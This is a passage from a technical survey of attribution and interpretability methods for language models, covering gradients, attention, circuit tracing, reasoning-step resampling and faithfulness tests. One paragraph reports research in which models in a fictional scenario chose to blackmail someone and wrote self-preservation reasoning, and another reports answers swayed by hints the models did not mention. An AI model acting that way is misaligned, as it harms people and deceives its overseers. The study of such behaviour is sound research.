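Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a path. The path is a straight line from a baseline input x′, which represents an absence of information, to the real input x:

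score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

In the example, the baseline has a = b = c = 0. At a fraction α of the way along the path, the slope is 0.8(1 − α)², which averages 0.8/3, or about 0.267, over the whole path. Each sentence gets this score, which here equals its Shapley value. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 0.8 here. For a real prompt, the software computes scores for the individual numbers in a token's embedding and adds them up to get the token's total.

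Choosing a baseline is difficult because text has no obvious equivalent of a blank image. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) starts from the embedding of the end-of-text token and takes 20 steps to the real embedding. Starting from zeros or from another token would give different scores. The points in between also don't correspond to any token, so the average includes slopes from inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

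### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer a more direct record of influence. Each layer of a typical language model contains many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A head may put most of its weight on one word of the prompt while the model is producing its answer, but this does not by itself show that the word caused the answer.

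An attention weight shows only how much a head copies from a position, not what it copies or whether later layers use it. After the first layers, each position also holds information about other tokens, so a large weight on one word may reflect the influence of its neighbour. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, cite earlier doubts about attention as an explanation. In 2019, for example, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not correlate well with gradients, and that they could often change the weights substantially with little effect on the output.

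Heads also differ in what they attend to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The response listed three distances. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those numbers in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging the weights over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

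Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a sentence s is

score of s = Σ over heads h of θ(h) × (attention from head h to s)

where the attention is summed over the sentence's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. Suppose sentence X gets 0.30 of the attention from a useful head and 0.02 from a useless one, while Y gets 0.05 and 0.60. A plain average favours Y, by 0.325 to 0.16. With coefficients θ of 1 and 0.1, X scores 0.302 and Y only 0.11.

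AT2 learns its coefficients, θ, from 2,000 training examples with 32 random ablations each. It chooses them to maximize the correlation between the total score of the parts left in the prompt after an ablation and the logit of the response's probability. This training takes about 64,000 forward passes and is done once per model. ContextCite, the linear surrogate from the same research group, needs at least 32 passes for every response, so AT2 takes less computation after about 2,000 responses. Explaining a new response with AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

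On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of ablations about as well as surrogates fitted to each response with many ablations, and better than gradients or averaged attention. It worked nearly as well when its training examples came from a general set of instructions instead of the task at hand. Attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but AT2 needed ablations to learn which heads were informative. Like ContextCite, AT2 adds up separate scores, so it is also unsuited to prompts that repeat a fact.

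### Carrying the target back to the prompt

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, LTP, that requires no training or ablations. A model computes the logit of a possible next token by taking the dot product of its last internal vector and a fixed vector for that token. LTP carries this fixed vector backwards through the layers to the prompt.

For example, suppose a model uses single numbers in place of vectors. A token's embedding is 2, and the only layer triples its input and adds the result to that input. If the fixed output vector is 1, the logit is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. LTP works backwards from the 1 and gets 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 at the layer's input. The token's score is its embedding times this number, 2 × 4 = 8, which equals the whole logit.

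LTP approximates each layer by a linear operation that fits the original run, because real layers do more than multiply. It divides the credit, equally by default, between content (the information that passes through a head or neuron) and control (the attention weights and gates that determine how much gets through). The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the prompt's length.

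Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with other methods using two tests. In the first, they set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, which should make the correct answer improbable. In the second, they zeroed the embeddings of all the other tokens instead, which should not make it improbable. The table gives the second result minus the first for Llama-3.1-8B, combined over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better. DePass, an earlier method, splits the internal vectors into parts and follows each part forwards.

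| Method | Completing known facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged over heads | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient did slightly better than random choice on known facts and worse on the other two tasks. Averaged attention beat integrated gradients on all three tasks and came close to LTP on reading comprehension, so the failure on Phi-3.5-mini does not apply to every model. LTP's advantage was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The test suits LTP because multiplying by an embedding estimates the effect of setting that embedding to zero. On the reading task, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452.

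Because LTP explains a logit rather than a probability, it can understate the influence of a word that works by making rival answers less likely. Jantsch and colleagues also expect the linear approximation to be less accurate when parts of the computation depend strongly on one another, as with the two instructions that cancel out.

### Circuit tracing

A token's score shows how much it mattered, but not what the model did with it. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the steps in between. Besides attention heads, each layer has artificial neurons that process the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so knowing which neurons were active explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' output using features, which are units that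 are easier to interpret. Only around a hundred features are active at each token. Many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas, and researchers identify the concept by reading the texts that activate the feature.

For a given prompt, the software then draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, along with error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from node s to node t has the weight

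A(s → t) = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The method holds attention weights fixed at their values for the given prompt, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A method that only scores the words in the prompt could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" both mattered, but it would have missed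 the step through Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a memorised association as well.

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude used the intermediate step in this case. However, they report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

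Fixed attention weights were a common reason for failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The original graph showed little more than an edge from "Sally" to "Sally", which doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score, the number from which a head computes its weight, into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. They found that the important heads were matching features for the names of aunts and uncles. Removing these features from the scores made Claude predict generic aunts' names instead. The method still doesn't automatically explain why a head favours one position over others.

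Others have reproduced the approach on open models, using tools that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the smaller Gemma-2-2B also uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. They add that each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, error nodes were so common that they hid the steps of interest.

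Better transcoders are gradually reducing this last problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 on 100 prompts, against 0.577 for a simpler design with the same number of active features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than from error nodes. More than a third of the influence in these graphs is therefore still unexplained.

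### When the model's own text becomes input

All of these methods explain one token or a fixed piece of text. A reasoning model writes a long chain of steps before its answer, and every step becomes input to the next. Suppose the prompt is "Anna buys 3 boxes of 4 apples. She eats 5. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Once it has written "12", it can finish the problem without the sentence about boxes. A researcher who removes that sentence but keeps the first step will find that the answer hardly changes, and may wrongly conclude that the sentence didn't matter.

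Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, also adds up indirect influences. It can use any method that scores how much earlier sentences influenced each sentence the model wrote. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the others so that the weights into each written sentence add up to 1. The influence along a path from a prompt sentence to the answer is the product of the path's weights, and the prompt sentence's final score is the sum over all such paths.

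Take three nodes from the apple problem: the sentence about boxes, the step "3 × 4 = 12" and the answer.

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| boxes | step | 0.9 |
| boxes | answer | 0.1 |
| step | answer | 0.6 |

The boxes contribute 0.1 to the answer directly and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 through the step, for a total of 0.64. The rest of the prompt has a weight of 0.1 into the step and 0.3 into the answer, so its total is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36. Counting only direct influence would have ranked the boxes last, behind the step at 0.6 and the rest of the prompt at 0.3.

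For longer responses, CAGE puts the weights in a matrix A, with a row for each receiving sentence and a column for each source. A² then contains the totals for paths of two edges, A³ for paths of three, and so on. With I as the identity matrix, the sum over all paths has a simple form:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series ends after a finite number of terms because influence only runs forwards in the text.

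Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods, including integrated gradients, and compared each with a version that counts only direct influence from the prompt. The main test deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the output became improbable. In one set of 40 comparisons, on multi-step questions and a task of listing facts from the prompt, CAGE did better every time, by 11 percent on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic problems, by 16 percent on average.

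The wins are consistent, but the 40 comparisons overlap because they reuse the same prompts and models and apply two similar measures to each deletion test. Some margins are tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 (lower is better). Walker and Ewetz also did not compare CAGE with surrogates such as ContextCite. A different test on the arithmetic problems is more informative about the missing steps. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompts and measured the share of the original sentences that received roughly equal credit. When they scored sentences by removing them one at a time, CAGE raised this share from 26 to 44 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Even with this large improvement, most of the original sentences still received too much or too little credit.

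The rules that keep the graph simple also limit what its scores mean. A sentence that made the answer less likely gets a weight of zero, the same as a sentence with no effect. Because the weights into each step must add up to 1, the final scores show each sentence's share of the influence, not how large that influence was. The prompt's sentences would still share a total of 1 even if the model would have given the same answer whatever the prompt contained. Multiplying weights along paths also assumes that influence passes through each step in proportion, which need not be true of a network. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative weights, or weights that don't add up to 1, made the results much worse, so these restrictions seem hard to drop.

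### Resampling a step

CAGE treats the written reasoning as given. If a step were missing, however, the model might write it a moment later or reach the same answer by another route. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this by letting the model continue. To test a sentence S, they cut the reasoning just before it and generate 100 continuations, then generate another 100 from just after it. They discard continuations that begin with a sentence too similar to S, and compare the final answers with the KL divergence, the measure used earlier to compare two prompts:

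importance of S = KL( answers without S ‖ answers with S )

Suppose that with the sentence, 80 of 100 continuations give the right answer and 20 give a particular wrong one. Without the sentence, 30 give the right answer and 70 give that wrong one. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. This method needs only black-box access, provided that the service shows the reasoning and lets the researcher continue from a chosen point.

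An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues compared this approach with resampling on 20 chains of reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model produced for ten hard mathematics problems. Calculations appeared most important when they forced an answer, but when they resampled, the most important sentences were those that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. A calculation often follows from an earlier plan, so the model will usually redo it if it is deleted.

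In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model began to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

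Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. The evidence that planning matters most therefore comes mainly from resampling, in one model and on problems it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The average chain had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so if each continuation is half that long, explaining one response takes around 30 million tokens.

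Resampling a sentence once may not remove its idea from the reasoning, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample again whenever the idea reappears. They call the number of attempts needed to remove it the sentence's resilience. They studied four models in a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out the plan had more effect. Someone reading the reasoning might well have mistaken self-preservation for the main cause of the blackmail.

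Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. An inserted sentence may therefore have no effect only because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, so any experiment that adds text to a model's reasoning calls for caution.

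The same technique can show where in the reasoning a feature of the prompt takes effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time.

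The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were copied from a chain of reasoning. The hint seems to have acted through many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Across the responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. The rise itself is weak evidence of this, because every copied chain ended in the hinted answer, and copying most of any such chain would make that answer more likely. Its gradual shape is better evidence, but a comparison with chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint.

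## Whether attribution scores predict what the model will do

Researchers have no independent way to know which parts of a prompt mattered. To judge a set of attribution scores, they use the scores to predict how a change to the prompt will affect the model's output, then make the change and check the prediction. Most comparisons between scoring methods rely on these tests, but the tests have flaws, and a method can perform better for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its scores.

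### Deleting or keeping the highest-scoring parts

The two most common tests come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the formulas as averages over many examples. For one prompt, they are

comprehensiveness = p(response | full prompt) − p(response | prompt without the top-scoring parts)

sufficiency = p(response | full prompt) − p(response | top-scoring parts only)

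Comprehensiveness measures how much deleting the top-scoring parts of the prompt lowers the probability of the response. Sufficiency measures how much keeping only those parts lowers it. If the scores are right, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be low. Sun instead counts how often the model's answer changes or stays the same, which also works when a service returns only text.

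The result depends on how many parts the researcher deletes. In the earlier four-sentence prompt, where any one of A, B and C is enough to raise the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, deleting one sentence gives a comprehensiveness of 0 for every method. Deleting three gives 0.8 for Shapley values, which rank A, B and C above the irrelevant D. Leave-one-out scores all four sentences 0, so the researcher has to pick three at random. This selects A, B and C a quarter of the time, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.2. Researchers therefore usually try several amounts. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of tokens.

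A deletion curve extends this to the whole prompt by removing tokens in order of score, a few at a time. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds them back in the same order. The best attribution method can differ between the two. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran both on Llama-3.1-8B with three classification tasks and counted how many answers changed. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal representation at a time, did best at deletion. DeepLIFT, which is related to the gradient methods, did best at insertion. On long film reviews, deleting tokens in order of their integrated gradients changed slightly fewer answers than deleting them in random order (16.9 against 17.7 percent). The same scores clearly beat random order at insertion.

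### Predicting the effect of a new ablation

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. A stricter test also uses their size, by checking whether they predict the effect of an ablation before anyone runs it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call this agreement and require

| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error the researcher will accept. For methods that give each part a separate score, the predicted change is the sum of the scores of the removed parts. The table applies this to the four-sentence prompt.

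| Sentences removed | True fall in probability | Leave-one-out predicts | Shapley values predict | Linear fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Shapley values rank the sentences perfectly but predict that removing A and B will have a large effect, when it has none. Leave-one-out correctly predicts that small removals change nothing, but it also predicts no change for the only removal that matters. If each sentence has an even chance of removal, leave-one-out has an average error of 0.1, against 0.3 for Shapley values, even though it predicts no change every time. Researchers therefore often report a correlation or R² instead, since a constant prediction does not score well on either. Shapley values and the linear weights both have a correlation of 0.65 with the true probability here, because their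 scores differ only in scale. The linear fits in the SPEX experiments showed that real prompts can be about as hard to predict.

Another possible check is whether the scores add up to the prompt's total effect. Some methods pass trivially because their formulas guarantee the right total (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Failing may not matter much either. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) computed integrated gradients for OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. This choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline to the real prompt, and the gradients miss these jumps. With 200 steps along the path, the total was typically off by 47 percent of the change it should have explained. The scores still beat random orderings for 91 percent of answer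 tokens in the deletion test and 78 percent in the insertion test. The size of the error in the total was only weakly related to how well the scores did (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22).

Nguyen also found that a deletion test has to measure the same quantity as the scores. Scoring prompt tokens by their effect on an answer token's logit, log-probability or probability gave three different rankings, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Scores that accurately describe effects on the logit could therefore do badly on a deletion test that measures probability.

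### Damaged prompts

A prompt with a fifth of its words missing is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike most of the text the model was trained on. The response may become less likely because the deleted words contained important information or because the remaining text is so unusual, and comprehensiveness includes both effects. If deleting any words makes the response much less likely, every attribution method scores well.

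Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare the top-scoring tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. They keep the top-scoring fifth of the tokens, remove the rest and compute

share retained = [ p(kept tokens) − p(empty text) ] / [ p(full text) − p(empty text) ]

where p is the probability of the model's original answer. In their example, a model calls "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" positive with probability 0.78, and 0.50 when the review is empty. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so those two words retain 0.22 / 0.28, or 79 percent, of the effect. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent.

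Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and four tasks. In 18 of the 56 combinations of score, model and task, the win rate was below 50 percent, meaning the chosen tokens usually did worse than random ones. Half of these win rates were between 45 and 50 percent, close to chance, but the lowest was 29.5 percent. Gradient scores accounted for 14 of the 18, often because they were highest for words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

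In another experiment, the parts were steps of written reasoning. On a set of common-sense questions, the steps that Llama-70B's explanations ranked highest beat random steps only 19 percent of the time, despite a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, a simple threshold on the raw score gave a different result from the random comparison 53 times. In 49 of those cases, the raw score was good but the result of the random comparison was not.

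Comparing against random sets is fairer because they suffer similar damage, but the result still depends on the kind of damage. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the tests with the unwanted tokens replaced by tokens from other examples, which keeps the text at its original length. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence implies another, switching from deletion to replacement lowered the win rate for attention from 86 to 43 percent, but the rate for gradients only from 84 to 83. On long film reviews, replacement gave most models higher win rates than deletion did, presumably because deleting four-fifths of a long review does more damage than replacing it with stray words. Neither procedure is clearly right, so Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and treating a large gap between them as real uncertainty.

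Across three models, the win rates barely correlated with how well the top-scoring tokens matched the words people had marked as important. Agreement with human judgement therefore doesn't settle whether attribution scores predict what the model will do.

The ranking of methods can also hold when the test procedure changes. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five methods on 100 examples with a small model, Tev1-0.8B. Replacing the top-scoring words with a mask marker instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness from 0.664 to 0.598 for the best method, a variant of SHAP. But the three methods that remove several words at once (the SHAP variant, LIME and standard SHAP) still did better than leave-one-out and random scores.

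### Training the model on missing text

The most direct reply to this objection is to train the model on prompts with parts missing. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues described Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling gaps. During training, the software replaces randomly chosen tokens with a mask token, and the model has to restore them. Training minimises

average over masked positions of [ − log p(original token | text with masks) ]

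The share of masked tokens varies at random from almost none to almost all, so the model receives both lightly masked text, as in a comprehensiveness test, and heavily masked text, as in a sufficiency test. The mask token comes to represent the absence of information at a position. An ordinary model has no such token, and improvising one can make attribution scores perform much worse. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on GPT-2, attention scores had a win rate of 60 percent when words were deleted, but only 13 percent when words were replaced with an "unknown word" marker.

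Others have proposed fine-tuning an existing model on damaged inputs before running the test. Basu and Chakraborty object that the results then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, which is the one people use. Steerling-8B avoids this problem because the model trained on masked text is also the one people would use. It comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, training a new model this way does not help explain a commercial model trained in the usual way.

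Madsen and colleagues distinguish validity, which means the model has learned to handle the changed prompts, from agreement, which means the scores predict what happens. Masked training secures validity for masked prompts, but agreement still depends on the scoring method. They define a token's score as the fall in the logit when the mask token replaces it, which is leave-one-out, but they compute integrated gradients from the mask token to the real one. These two methods can give very different scores, as they did for the three redundant sentences. The path between the tokens also passes through mixtures of the two, which training never included. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the concepts inside the model, so they don't show how closely the token scores match the effects of masking.

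### Scores that leave more text in place

Some tests avoid a sharp cut-off between top-scoring tokens and the rest. Zhao and Shan proposed one in 2024 that treats each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. The software draws a random selection on this basis, sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. It measures this with the Hellinger distance, where p and q are the probabilities of a token before and after the change:

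H = √[ ½ Σ over tokens of (√p − √q)² ]

With H₀ as the distance when all the embeddings are zero, the test's version of sufficiency is

soft sufficiency = (H₀ − H) / H₀

with negative values set to zero. Higher is better, unlike in the ERASER version. For comprehensiveness, the software keeps each token with probability 1 minus its score and reports H / H₀.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on soft sufficiency just by giving every token a high score. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so higher scores leave the model with more of the prompt. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention.

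| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method, because they kept the most words. In January 2026, Huang and Chan proposed a correction that makes every method keep the same expected share π of the tokens. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

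average of (score)^α = π

Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.81 and 0.01 and the target share is 0.5. Their average, 0.41, is too low. Raising each score to the power α = ½ gives 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5 and keep the same order. Repeating the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent gives a curve, and the area under it is the method's result.

The correction moved random scores from second place to last on the same film reviews, and moved Value Zeroing from last place into the top two. No method had clearly the best average for sufficiency across five datasets. Grad-ELLM had the best average for comprehensiveness, but Huang and Chan used its results on these measures to choose its number of layers for each model and dataset, which may explain some of its lead. Random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods at comprehensiveness on each of the two main models. At sufficiency,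 the real methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the prompt remained. The models may need surrounding text to do the task at all, or the methods may put the most important tokens in the wrong order.

Equalising the amount of text doesn't make the damaged prompts more natural, since zeroed embeddings are also unlike ordinary input. Equalising is simpler when a test deletes whole tokens. Sun deletes the same number of distinct tokens for every explanation, whether it scores single words or groups of words.

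### The impossibility theorems

A fair test can show that a set of scores fails. More generally, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further knowledge of the model, scores from a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds to changes near the given input.

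Two properties define the family. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the output for the baseline x′:

Σ over features j of (score of j) = f(x) − f(x′)

When the baseline is a set of inputs, as in SHAP, the last term is an average over that set. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, it gives feature j the same score it would give if fⱼ were the entire model.

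Let a model with a single input compute f(x) = x(1 − x), with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. Since f(1) and f(0) are both 0, every complete method must give the input a score of 0. But the slope, 1 − 2x, is −1 at the input, so lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.09. Integrated gradients gives a score of 0 because it averages the slope, which falls steadily from +1 to −1 between the baseline and the input. The function x(x − 1) also gets a score of 0, but its slope at the input is +1, so lowering x slightly lowers the output. A function that is always 0 gets the same score, and its output never changes. A score of 0 therefore does not show whether lowering the input slightly will raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

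The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score φ, the model's curve can follow that behaviour near the input, then bend farther out so that its value at the baseline is f(x) − φ. Completeness then forces the score to be φ, whatever the curve does near the input. If there are other features, the model can ignore them, and linearity ensures that they don't affect the score. The construction needs a baseline outside the neighbourhood of the input and a type of model flexible enough to bend between that neighbourhood and the baseline, which ordinary neural networks are.

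Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses only the score. Suppose a rule has to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it answers "falling", and let its specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it answers "rising". Some rising model and some falling model have the same score, so the rule must treat them alike. Therefore

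specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether SHAP and integrated gradients do better on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. They tested how well attribution scores predicted whether the output was sensitive to a feature, and whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. None of the experiments used text.

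### How far the theorems apply to prompts

The proof covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. A sentence that an experimenter either keeps or removes has only two values, so there are no values between the input and the baseline where the function could depart from a straight line. If that sentence is the only part of the prompt that varies, completeness makes its score exactly equal to the effect of removing it. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to most scores that researchers compute by ablation.

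Such scores can still mislead when effects cancel out, as the Shapley values of 0 did for the two instructions that each reverse the answer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can also rank features wrongly when each has only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues motivate their work partly with a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. Their theorem may not cover the study directly, because each criterion is either applied or dropped, but effects that cancel out could still produce a value near zero.

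The theorem is more relevant when the question is about rewording. A position in a prompt can hold thousands of different words, and a score for deleting one of them doesn't show how the model would respond to a synonym. The theorem applies more directly to integrated gradients on embeddings, which vary continuously, but a tiny change to an embedding doesn't correspond to any prompt a user could write.

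Nguyen argues that the theorem doesn't apply to integrated gradients in mixture-of-experts models because the scores don't sum to the required total. Being exempt from a proof of unreliability is not evidence that the scores are reliable. The evidence in their favour is that they beat random orderings in deletion and insertion tests. Those tests don't measure what the theorem covers, because a ranking can identify useful tokens without showing how the output would respond to a slight change in one of them.

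### Choosing the question before the method

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model to find out. For questions about very small changes to a continuous input, the gradient is enough. For larger changes, the reliable method is to try many of them. They give the example of testing whether changing ten pixels of an image by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90 percent of the time and never report one that doesn't exist. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

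Questions about prompts often take much less computation to answer. With access to probabilities, an experimenter can test the effect of removing a sentence, or every known copy of a fact, in two forward passes. Attribution scores still help decide which of a thousand sentences to try first. Once the list is short, the experimenter can also replace a sentence with an equally natural one, which avoids much of the damage that deletion causes.

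## Finding causes by editing the prompt

An ablation removes part of a prompt. A counterfactual edit replaces it, so that the new prompt differs from the original in one meaningful way and still reads like something a person might send. For example, it might change "man" to "woman" in a description of a patient with chest pain. The researcher then runs the model again on the edited prompt. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that each new run gives only one of the outputs that the edited prompt could have produced. The effect of an edit is therefore a difference between two rates:

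effect = rate of the behaviour after the edit − rate before it

Four precautions make this difference easier to interpret. The edit should be as small as possible, since every extra change is another possible cause. It should also change only one meaningful thing, which can be hard. If the patient has prostate cancer, changing "man" to "woman" also introduces a contradiction, and the model may react to that. The researcher needs many responses to each version to estimate the two rates. The researcher should also decide beforehand how large a difference will count as an effect; otherwise, almost any difference could qualify.

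### Separating meaning from wording

Even a careful edit changes the wording as well as the meaning. In an experiment on 919 medical exam questions in *Compared to What?*, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9 percent of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed it 14.1 percent of the time. Without this comparison, the first figure would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

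A paraphrase used as a baseline for an edit has to change about as much text as the edit does. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5 to 60 percent. *Compared to What?* used matched paraphrases to repeat an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests found that an edit had a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all 5 involved exaggerated, emotional language and the smaller of two models. Comparing an edit only with repeated runs of the original prompt was not enough. That comparison found effects in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of the 14 were no longer found when the edits were compared with paraphrases.

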